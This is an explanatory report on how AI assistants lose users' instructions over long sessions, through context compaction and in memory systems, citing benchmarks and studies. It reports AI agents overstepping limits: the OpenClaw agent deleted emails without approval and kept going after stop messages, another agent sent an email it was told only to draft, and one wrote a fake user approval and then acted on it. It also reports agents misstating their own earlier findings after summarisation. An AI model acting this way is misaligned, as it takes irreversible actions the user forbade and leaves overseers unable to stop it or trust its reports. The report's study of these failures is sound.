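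Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the best-known test of length alone, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on simple tasks. According to jeybird248's *Literature Review*, the question and the passage that answered it stayed the same while irrelevant text grew around them. Performance became less reliable as the text grew. It fell faster when the question had little in common with the passage, or when the text contained similar but wrong passages. The meal plan has both problems, since "a quick salad" has no words in common with "no nuts" and the pasted recipes may well contain almonds.

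Greyling notes in *LLM Context Rot* that Chroma has a commercial interest in this result, because its software supplies models with selected passages instead of long texts. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and finding a fact is a different task from obeying a rule.

Tests that check a rule over many turns are closer to the meal plan. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,446 rules that people had given to chatbots, such as a ban on pronouns, and tested whether models followed them in simulated conversations of 50 turns. When a single rule was given in the first turn, compliance fell by 26 percent on average by the last turn. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12 percent.

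In some conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to the level of the first turn, even at turn 41, so a long context did not stop the models from following a fresh rule. The age of the rule seems to matter more than the length of the text, although compliance also fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start. These results come from ten open-weight models and a light version of Gemini, so the strongest commercial models are missing. They also cover only rules about style and format, because Canaverde and colleagues left out rules about content, such as "no nuts".

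Developers' instructions weaken in the same way. In 2024, another group led by a researcher named Li found that models drifted from their assigned character within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested fading attention as a cause. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) points out that this result came from LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself, so it is now mostly of historical interest. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues in which several kinds of model became less compliant as conversations grew longer.

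Voice assistants can also get worse at their tasks as a conversation goes on. In *IHBench* (2026), a test in which they have to recover after an interruption, 24 of 26 configurations declined. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5. Open-weight configurations declined about three times as fast as commercial ones.

Other evidence suggests that the decline is avoidable. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, under three conversation states. GPT-5 was almost stable and succeeded in all three states in 76 of 100 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more clearly, and one of the smaller open models lost nearly all of its performance.

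### Position in the window

A rule's position in the text can matter as well as its age. "Lost in the Middle", a 2023 experiment that Greyling summarises, found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a text and much worse when it was in the middle. Those models are long out of date, but Laban and colleagues found a milder form of the pattern in conversations. In their summarising task, the user supplied new documents in every turn. By the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8 percent to documents from the second or third. Documents from the first turn were also cited more often than those from the middle turns, and the effect was weaker in the stronger models.

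This puts "no nuts" in a fairly good position, because the user said it in her first message. But in an assistant with many tools, pages of system text and tool descriptions may come before that message. A rule the user adds in turn 6 is in a worse position, because it has a long stretch of text on either side.

### Many rules at once

By turn 14 the user has also set a budget, ruled out Monday fish and asked for packed lunches. Small failure rates compound across rules as they do across an agent's steps. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden words 95 percent of the time when that was its only instruction. A model that followed each of ten independent rules at that rate would follow all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

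This arithmetic explains why something goes wrong, but adding rules does not make nuts any more likely if the assistant still follows each rule 95 percent of the time. Other rules could cause the walnut salad only by making the assistant less likely to follow the rule against nuts, for example by conflicting with it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions grows. A request for cheap, filling, meatless dinners that take ten minutes never mentions nuts, but it makes them a more attractive ingredient.

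Strong models can follow a fair number of rules before their performance drops. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 required keywords in their output. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined sharply. A family meal plan with five or six rules is probably well below that threshold, but including a keyword is easy, and the threshold may be lower for harder rules.

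Mixed rules spread over several turns are much harder to follow. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test from November, found that the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4 percent of the tasks with verifiable results. The average across all the models was 25.1 percent. On average, the models met individual constraints only 37.5 percent of the time, partly because many of the constraints required precise control over the form of the text.

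Canaverde and colleagues compared giving three rules at once with adding them one by one. Compliance with all active rules fell by 38 percent between the first and last turns when the user gave the rules together, and by 63 percent when the user added them separately. The second figure overstates the difference because those conversations began with a single, easier rule. But even after the user added the third rule, compliance was lower than in conversations that had all three from the start. Users tend to add rules as they think of them, which is harder for the model.

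### Rules that a model can repeat and still break

The assistant may still be able to state the rule about nuts even when it seems to have forgotten it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, pressed them over several turns to improve their proposals, and asked them along the way to restate the constraints. It measured how often a model broke a constraint that it had restated correctly. The rate was above 50 percent for four of the seven models according to one automated judge, and for six of the seven according to another.

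The judges' results differ, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, the result means that asking "Do you remember what I said about nuts?" does not test whether an assistant will apply the rule. A correct answer shows that the rule is in the window and that the model can retrieve it when the question mentions it, but the request for a salad does not mention it.

Later requests can also weaken a rule without directly contradicting it. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a test in which the first turn demands a formal academic tone, and later turns ask for something slightly more conversational and then for a personal anecdote. A user who has told a meal planner to avoid nuts might ask for something crunchier in turn 9 and more protein in turn 12. A person would still avoid nuts, but a model may give the newer requests more weight.

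### Finding the cause of the walnut salad

A developer with a record of the conversation could find out what went wrong by changing one thing at a time and rerunning turn 14. Each version needs many runs because the output varies by chance. If the original conversation produces responses containing nuts in 20 of 100 runs, a change that reduces this to 3 of 100 has probably removed a cause.

| Suspected cause | Change to the conversation | Result that would support it |
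|---|---|---|
| Distance and newer text | Remove unrelated text between turns 1 and 14 | Fewer salads with nuts |
| Position | Keep the length the same and move the rule to the start, middle and end | Most nuts when the rule is in the middle |
| Number of rules | Remove the other rules and keep the rest | Fewer salads with nuts |
| Early wrong assumption | Replace the assistant's replies with neutral text of the same length | Fewer salads with nuts |

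Moving the rule changes both its position and its distance from the salad request, but the two would have different effects. If distance causes the failures, nuts should appear most often when the rule is at the very start. If position causes them, nuts should be fairly rare when the rule is at the start and most common when it is in the middle.

Repeating "no nuts" in turn 14 is the obvious remedy, but it is a poor test of why the instruction lost force. It makes the rule recent, puts it in a good position and corrects any assumption about lunches, all at once, so you couldn't tell from a nut-free salad which change had helped.

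In this conversation, the early assumption is the first thing to check, because there have been only fourteen turns, the rule came in the user's first message, and there are only a handful of other rules. The user can check by scrolling up to see whether every plan since turn 2 has marked the lunches as nut-free but not the dinners.

Once a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise starting a new one with all the requirements in a single message. They suggest asking the assistant to gather everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into the new conversation. This removes the old wrong answers and puts the scattered rules in one place, but it depends on the assistant including the instruction about nuts in its summary.

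## How summarising a long session deletes instructions

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. If the summary omits a rule, such as "no nuts" for a meal plan, the model can no longer read that rule. Without compaction, the rule would still be in the conversation, even if it had less effect on the model's responses. The user could notice the omission if she had asked for a list of her instructions, but compaction is automatic and she may never see the summary.

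### From a full window to a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition that starts compaction as

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the session so far in tokens, $L$ is the limit of the context window, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual fraction at 90 to 95 percent. With a window of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.9, compaction would start at 180,000 tokens, or about 450 pages.

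The software then gives the session to a language model, usually the one that has been doing the work, and asks for a summary. Anthropic's standard request is for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention the user's rules. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, uses a request from a coding tool called Pi, which sets fixed headings for the summary, including one for constraints and preferences.

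Finally, the software starts a fresh context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to carry on. Some products also keep the last few messages word for word. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original text was on average 182 times as long as the summary. The summaries also stayed about the same length however much text went into them. When the input grew tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, one summariser's output grew by only about a quarter, from 672 to 857 tokens.

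Suppose a user says, "Sort my inbox into folders, and ask me before deleting anything." Two hours later, the session contains hundreds of emails, a dozen new folders and that one instruction about deleting. To continue sorting, the model needs the folder names and the place where it stopped. It doesn't need the instruction yet because it hasn't tried to delete anything. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules disappear because a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task and leaves out rules it needs only to continue correctly. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

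The next compaction starts from the first summary, so a rule missing from that summary stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her email after she had told it to wait. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent that runs on the user's computer and is most useful when it has complete access to their digital life, including mail and calendar.

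Yue had first tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. One command contained a note with the plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not already on a keep list. Another note was to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it and killed all the processes.

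TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The posts Willison quotes give no number, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the event only as a reported attempt to delete emails.

According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. No one has independently confirmed this, but it fits the circumstances fairly well, since a large inbox could have filled the window and a small one would not have. The mention of a keep list also suggests that the agent still had some results of its sorting when it broke the rule. A summary built around the task would keep those results but lose the instruction.

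Other causes are possible. When someone on X suggested that OpenClaw might have had instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as adding, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." The rule may also have stayed in the context window but had too little effect on the output. Reading the summary would show whether it included the rule.

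The agent's failure to stop looks like a separate fault from compaction, because Yue sent the stop messages after the deletions had begun. The software may have held the messages back until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on.

### Why the agent's confession proves little

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act until she approved. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken at face value, this answer contradicts her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction.

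But Yue's question stated the rule, which put it back in the context window. "Yes, I remember" was then a natural continuation whether or not the summary had kept the original instruction. The model had only the text in the context window to go on, with no separate record of why it had deleted the emails.

Experiments with coding agents show that an agent's account of its earlier work can be unreliable after compaction. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) read the reasoning that agents wrote after a summary had replaced their history. In the clearest cases, the agents mistook the summarising model's judgement for their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim from the summary, although the agent had concluded the opposite in the original session.

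OpenClaw would probably have written much the same apology whether it had lost the rule or ignored it, so the apology is weak evidence for either explanation. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that OpenClaw also promised "It won't happen again". That promise was also text in the session, so another compaction could remove it too unless the software saved it elsewhere.

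### Recreating the inbox

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. They built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and set up an agent that could list, read and delete emails, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting emails too early.

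When a session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the same summary request as OpenClaw. A script then told the agent to continue, with messages such as "Keep going", and never approved a deletion. Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before the sessions were summarised. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule requiring approval. In one session the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

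Of the 100 sessions, 25 started from a summary that still contained the rule. Agents made unapproved deletions in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). The 8 percent is a rough figure because those 25 sessions came from just five summaries. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that read on past 100,000 tokens without compaction, and some of those agents might have started deleting too. The gap is still good evidence that losing the rule matters, which makes Yue's explanation plausible, but the experiment can't show that this is what happened to her.

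### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test of standing instructions, which they call side constraints. They wrote 15 of them, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted each into 50 long sessions, which were chats, tasks with tools or web research. On average, 17 percent of the rules survived compaction, but the results varied widely. Two methods that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost none of the rules. Given the same summary request, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the rules in research sessions and 6.7 percent in chats.

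They also collected 126 rules that people had written into real software requests, along with the sessions in which coding agents carried out those requests. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of these rules. The test did not include GPT-5.4-mini or any larger commercial model, so the best current assistants may keep more.

Other experiments found much higher survival, at least after a single compaction.

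| Test | Rules | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | 15 rules, each in 50 sessions of three kinds | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues, natural rules | 126 from coding sessions | 28.6% at most |
| Zahn and Chana | 20 in one simulated conversation | 91%, 62% and 46% after one, two and three rounds |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

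In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) worked 20 project rules into an 88-turn conversation. Each rule was mentioned once, in passing, and differed from what a model would do by default, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of three. The software then summarised the conversation repeatedly, with more work between rounds. The first round kept 91 percent of the rules, but only 46 percent survived three rounds. If every round had kept 91 percent, about 75 percent would have survived. The summaries also became more compressed each time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from repetition and how much from tighter space.

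The model went back to the ordinary defaults without any warning that a rule was missing. Its answers sounded as confident as before, so only someone who remembered the original rule would have noticed. Zahn and Chana were testing their own alternative, a database of separate facts, which kept every rule. They therefore had an interest in summaries doing badly, but Wang and colleagues found losses at least as large.

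Salle and colleagues used a language model to extract 269 constraints from real sessions between people and coding agents, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. Their 81 percent retention rate includes descriptions of what to build, which a summary of the task would naturally contain. Only 6.2 percent of those were lost. Constraints like "Ask me before deleting anything" were lost more often. The rate was 35.9 percent for instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent for limits on what the agent could do or touch.

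Even for those, the survival rate was about 64 percent, more than twice the best result for Wang and colleagues' natural rules. Stronger models probably account for part of the difference. In another test by Salle and colleagues, with three rules per task, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Survival rates differ between assistants, but in both studies summaries often dropped rules about conduct.

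### Wording and position

Users can make a summary a little more likely to keep a rule by rewording it. In Wang and colleagues' tool sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1 percent of plainly worded rules when given Anthropic's summary request. It kept 18.5 percent when the rule began "For the rest of this session", 22.0 percent when the rule was called an important constraint, and 24.1 percent when the wording did both. With Pi's request, it kept 24.4 percent of the plain rules and between 36 and 38 percent of the reworded ones.

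Position made more difference. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b kept a rule with Pi's request, depending on where the user had stated it.

| Position of the rule | Session of 50,000 tokens | Session of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think a rule survives more often when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the session. Rules at the start, where people usually state them, survived least often. This differs from the "Lost in the Middle" experiment, where the start was not the worst position.

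Repeating a rule also helped. Survival rose quickly over the first ten repetitions and levelled off at around thirty, but few people would repeat an instruction even ten times. Changing the summary request helped more. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting rule, survival in chats rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for one model and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for another, though both still lost most rules.

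### Why benchmarks miss the loss

Although compaction removes many instructions, it barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three demanding agent benchmarks. Salle and colleagues had the models reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse at reproducing research papers when the threshold was low.

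Meanwhile, the summaries left out more and more of the rules. The program-building tasks had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the assistant had been told to include constraints that should persist.

A benchmark score may not show this because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is saved in files. After compaction, the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading those files, but they don't contain the rules. The score also measures whether the program works, and an agent can write a working program while breaking a rule.

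Salle and colleagues then scored any run that broke a rule as zero. The adjusted scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. But runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to break a rule.

In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 rules that had dropped out and later became relevant (29 percent), compared with 26 of the 137 surviving rules (19 percent). That difference could easily be chance. Half of the dropped rules never became relevant again. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule on two of the program-building tasks, ten did so before any compaction.

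So an agent does not always break a rule that compaction has dropped, and it can break one without compaction. Wang and colleagues' controlled tests give clearer evidence of harm. In one, they tested a model on six rules and could check directly whether it followed them. It did so 73.4 percent of the time with the full session and 31.8 percent with only the summary. When the full session contained no rule, the model still behaved as the rule required 27.8 percent of the time. After compaction, therefore, it behaved almost as if the user had never stated the rule. In one example, the user had asked the model to draft emails but never send them. When told to let Sarah know about a late arrival, it sent the email.

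### What a summary can change besides facts

Woolford and Suzuki studied a subtler loss. In one session they found, a coding agent had worked out and chosen a fix for a problem with copying text from a terminal, but had not started building it. After compaction, the agent settled on a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

They saved the session just before that compaction and continued it from there many times, using different methods. Without compaction, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's ordinary summary, it did so in 13 of 35 runs, and with a popular add-on that shortens the history mechanically, in 12 of 35. Woolford and Suzuki's own method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word, was the best of the three, with 24 of 35.

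In 26 of the 35 runs with an ordinary summary, the summary stated as fact that the approach could not work. The agent had considered and resolved that doubt before compaction, but the summary repeated the doubt as a conclusion and left out the reasoning that had answered it. This is a single case, and the researchers designed the method that did best, though they had registered their predictions in advance. The difference was even larger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with the ordinary summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method.

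Users of coding agents report related problems after compaction, including agents that revive rejected ideas, confuse who said what, and act on plans still awaiting approval. Woolford and Suzuki also cite work by Wenhui Chu, who found summaries containing approvals the user had never given and agents that acted on those approvals. An assistant organising a dinner could make the same kind of mistake. If it summarises "asked Anna whether Thursday works" as "Thursday works for Anna", the name and day are still there, but it may book the table before Anna has answered.

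### What carries over to the household

Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, and none of the four papers tested Alexa+, Siri AI or Gemini for Home, so their survival rates are not predictions for those assistants. Compaction is a risk in long jobs, such as sorting a large inbox or comparing dozens of products, and is unlikely to affect short requests such as setting a timer or turning on a lamp.

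The difference between what an agent can recover and what it can't probably does carry over to household assistants. After compaction, an assistant can check the calendar, mail folders and shopping cart to see what it has done, but none of these contains the instruction "ask me before deleting anything". Unless the software has saved that rule outside the session, the assistant could find it only in the summary.

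Household conversations may be harder to summarise than coding sessions. Most of the summarisers did worst on Wang and colleagues' chats, which moved from one topic to another, and the open-weight ones kept at most 3.3 percent of the rules in them. An assistant that handles recipes, messages and lights in one continuous conversation would face a similar mix of topics. But the researchers built each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a real family's day would probably be easier to summarise.

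### Keeping the rules in a separate register

Software can store the user's rules separately instead of relying on the summary to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small language model check each user message for an instruction meant to last. If it found one, it added a one-sentence version to a register. When the session was summarised, the software attached the whole register to the end of the summary. The main model and the summariser needed no changes.

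The register kept between 90.3 and 95.1 percent of the rules across the three kinds of session. Compliance, measured by a choice between two actions, rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Checking the messages in a session of 100,000 tokens took at most about 13 seconds.

These results are impressive, but the rules in this test began "For the rest of this session", which makes them much easier to identify than rules mentioned in passing. The small model was also told to leave out anything uncertain. It did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for the user's approval, and missed about one in six of them in chats. Woolford and Suzuki's method keeps all the user's messages word for word, which would avoid the need to identify rules, but they did not measure how many rules survived. A register also needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn, and the one Wang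 and colleagues describe can only add rules.

Even a complete register only restores the rule to the model's context, and the model may still break it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. A delete tool that refused to run until the user pressed a button would have prevented the deletions in both sessions.

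## Saved memories and reminders that fail later

A rule about deleting emails has to last for one long session, but many requests have to last for weeks. A user may want an assistant to use a fact or preference in later conversations, or to do something at a certain time or when a certain event happens. Either request can fail long after the assistant has agreed to it, when the user has stopped thinking about it.

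### From a remark to a delivery

Suppose a user lives at 14 Pine Street in Seattle, and her assistant has saved that address. In June she moves to Portland and asks, "How do I set up electricity at 82 Alder Street?" In August, in a new conversation, she says, "Order more dog food." The food will reach her only if the assistant saved the new address from her June question, recorded it correctly, retrieves it in August and no longer uses the old one.

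*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and Coze, two chat assistants that saved facts about their users, on facts that users mentioned indirectly. For example, a user asking about car insurance might reveal that they had just bought a car. Most of Coze's errors occurred because it had never recorded the relevant fact.

Memory systems, which developers add to assistants to store and retrieve facts about users, have the same weakness. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gave five of them long simulated conversations and compared what each one saved with a list of what it should have saved. MemOS saved 74 percent of the facts, and the others saved between 15 and 43 percent. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so its lead deserves some caution. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a newer system, a small model trained to extract facts, scored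 almost 97 percent on the same test.

The stored note can also be wrong or incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' test, ChatGPT usually recorded a fact straight away but often altered it later while compressing the user's history. For example, "82 Alder Street, Portland" might become "moved to Portland", which is true but omits the street address needed for a delivery.

Software can also save things the user never said. Chen and colleagues had the simulated assistant make false remarks that the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS excluded only 45 percent of these from memory. Memobase excluded 81 percent, but it also missed more real facts than any other system tested. An assistant's guess, such as "I'll assume deliveries go to your office", could therefore be saved as the user's delivery address.

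In August the software has to find the address among everything it has saved. Many systems convert each note and each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then retrieve the notes closest to the request. The request "Order more dog food" is closer to a note about the dog's diet than to one about an address. A search for "delivery address" would return both addresses, in notes that differ only in the street and city.

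When Zahn and Chana ran similarity searches on sets of near-identical facts, the right fact came first only 20 percent of the time, no better than picking at random from the similar facts. They built those sets to be confusing, but an old and a new address are easy to confuse in much the same way. Their software found the right fact every time when it switched to looking up facts by exact labels, like the fields on a form.

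### Old facts that outlast a correction

Replacing the old address is the hardest step. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact is no longer true. In one, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The researchers placed both remarks in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens and tested three kinds of question.

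The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall score of nine models, 55.2 percent. The example questions are adapted to the user who moved. An indirect change affects the old fact through something else, as when a broken leg rules out cycling to work.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct after a direct change | Correct after an indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|
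| Asks about the old fact | "Do I still live in Seattle?" | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | "Since I live in Seattle, which garden centre should I use?" | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact | "Where can I buy plants this weekend?" | 71% | 55% |

None of the other eight models answered more than 5 percent of the questions in the middle row correctly. This is worrying because people often phrase requests that way. Someone who says "send it to the usual address" may not remember that the address the assistant saved is out of date.

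Most of the memory systems in the test did no better than a plain model. When LightMem, the best of them, received a new fact, its search found the old version among the top three entries about 60 percent of the time. But the software flagged only 3.3 percent of those old entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory. When a question mentioned the old fact, the search ranked the old version first more than 84 percent of the time.

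Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides whether to retire old entries each time new information arrives. The prototype raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. It was much better than Gemini at rejecting outdated assumptions but worse on questions that mentioned neither fact.

A model can also use an old fact when the new one is in its context window. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions with all the necessary conversations in context. The model got 36 wrong, and automated judges attributed 16 of those errors, about 5 percent of all the questions, to an outdated or incomplete version of a fact. Human annotators attributed fewer errors to this cause. But on the paper's own test, which revises facts repeatedly over many sessions, the same model got only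 15 percent right when it read the whole conversation.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit requests to change or delete saved information, such as "Change my address to 82 Alder Street," on five memory setups. At most 3.66 percent of the changes took full effect. Deletions succeeded 47 percent of the time in the best setup, 19 percent in another and never in the other three.

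Under the strict standard for changes, an assistant had to know the original facts and, after the change, give only the new answer to questions that depended on it. A system that updated the street but still recommended the old local vet would fail. The researchers also connected the systems through their own software, which left out some built-in features, such as one system's delete command. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a simple address change fails in a finished product, but they show that related facts often stay out of date.

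### Scores on tests of long-term memory

LongMemEval became a standard test of these abilities. It has 500 questions about a user's past conversations, which run to about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version. The questions test whether an assistant can recall a single fact, combine facts from several conversations, use the latest version of a fact, reason about dates, and decline to answer when the user never gave the information.

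In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type much shorter histories into the real products and then ask 97 of the questions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58 percent correctly, compared with 92 percent when GPT-4o had the full history in its context window. The products were particularly weak at combining facts from several conversations. ChatGPT with GPT-4o got 44 percent of those questions right, and Coze with the same model got 15 percent.

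Scores have risen since then. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published results for memory systems on LongMemEval at 68 to 85 percent, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. Goel and colleagues ran their five setups under the same conditions with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the best reached 73.2 percent. A baseline that put recent history directly into the context window reached 51 percent.

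On BEAM, with histories of a million tokens, the longest in this comparison, the best system scored 60 percent and the baseline 30 percent. Yet the baseline had the highest score on STALE, at 70 percent. No setup was best at everything, and a high score for recalling facts is weak evidence that a system can replace them.

OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists the company's own measurements, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. These are large improvements, but at 82.8 percent ChatGPT would still fail to recall about one fact in six.

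### Scheduled reminders and recalled ones

Once the reminder to call the plumber is in the reminders app, it no longer depends on the language model. If the model set the wrong time or place, the user can correct the reminder in the app before it goes off.

A reminder like "When I mention Anna, tell me to return her book" doesn't give the app a time or place that could trigger it. The instruction has to be in the context window when the user next mentions Anna, and the model has to connect it with a message about something else. If the user mentions her in a later conversation, the software must also have saved the instruction and must retrieve it then.

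In psychology, prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests it in language models with 1,265 tasks. In a typical task, the user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes, "I've arrived." The model should then remind the user about the cello without being asked.

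The researchers also asked direct questions about the same conversations, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98 percent of these correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of text. But it gave unprompted reminders over 90 percent of the time when it had only the relevant messages, and under 40 percent of the time at 100,000 tokens. The model could still find the fact when asked, so most missed reminders came from failing to connect it with the new message.

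Explicitly asking for a reminder helps. In the standard tasks, the user only mentions the fact. When Zhang and colleagues added a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget", GPT-4.1's score on tasks like the cello one rose from 57 to 100 percent in short conversations and from 32 to 81 percent at 40,000 tokens. The scores fell back to 60 and 41 percent, respectively, when the final message also contained another request, as in "I've arrived, find me a coffee shop".

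The instruction about Anna is easier to act on than the one about the cello, because her name appears in both the instruction and the message that should trigger it. In the task category with this kind of overlap, performance stayed at around 90 percent even at 100,000 tokens. An instruction such as "remind me about the book when I'm near her flat" would probably be harder, since the user might mention only being at the bakery next door.

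Newer reasoning models miss fewer reminders but give more unnecessary ones, so a user might keep hearing about a book that Anna already has. When there was no competing request, GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high gave the right reminder in 98 percent of short conversations and 93 percent of 40,000-token ones. In other short conversations, where the user had already dealt with the problem or made the reminder unnecessary, it responded correctly only 44 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o.

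Memory systems have trouble here because a similarity search looks for notes that resemble the latest message, and "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a note about a cello. Across all the tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 60 percent with the whole conversation in its context window and between 41 and 53 percent with three search-based systems. It scored 62 percent with a simplified version of the memory system Letta, which always keeps a short list of important facts in the context window, so the model doesn't depend on a search to find them.

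Delayed instructions can fail even within a single reply. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting instructions along with extra tasks such as arithmetic problems, in more than 8,000 prompts. Compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent. It fell most, by up to 50 percent, for instructions about the end of the reply, such as closing with a set phrase. The models still mostly followed bans, such as one on commas, perhaps because bans apply to every word rather than at one particular moment. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so the estimated differences between types are rough.

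Marking the instruction as important and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. Some of that gain may have come from the models having less to do, since those prompts left out the original writing task.

A scheduled reminder is safer for Anna's book. If the user knows that Anna is coming on Thursday, they can say "remind me at five on Thursday to get Anna's book out", which ties the reminder to a set time.

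### How to check that an assistant has saved something

An assistant that answers "I'll remember that" may not have saved anything, because the model can write that sentence without making the tool call that saves a memory. Asking "What's my new address?" in the same conversation doesn't show whether the address was saved, because it is still in the model's context window.

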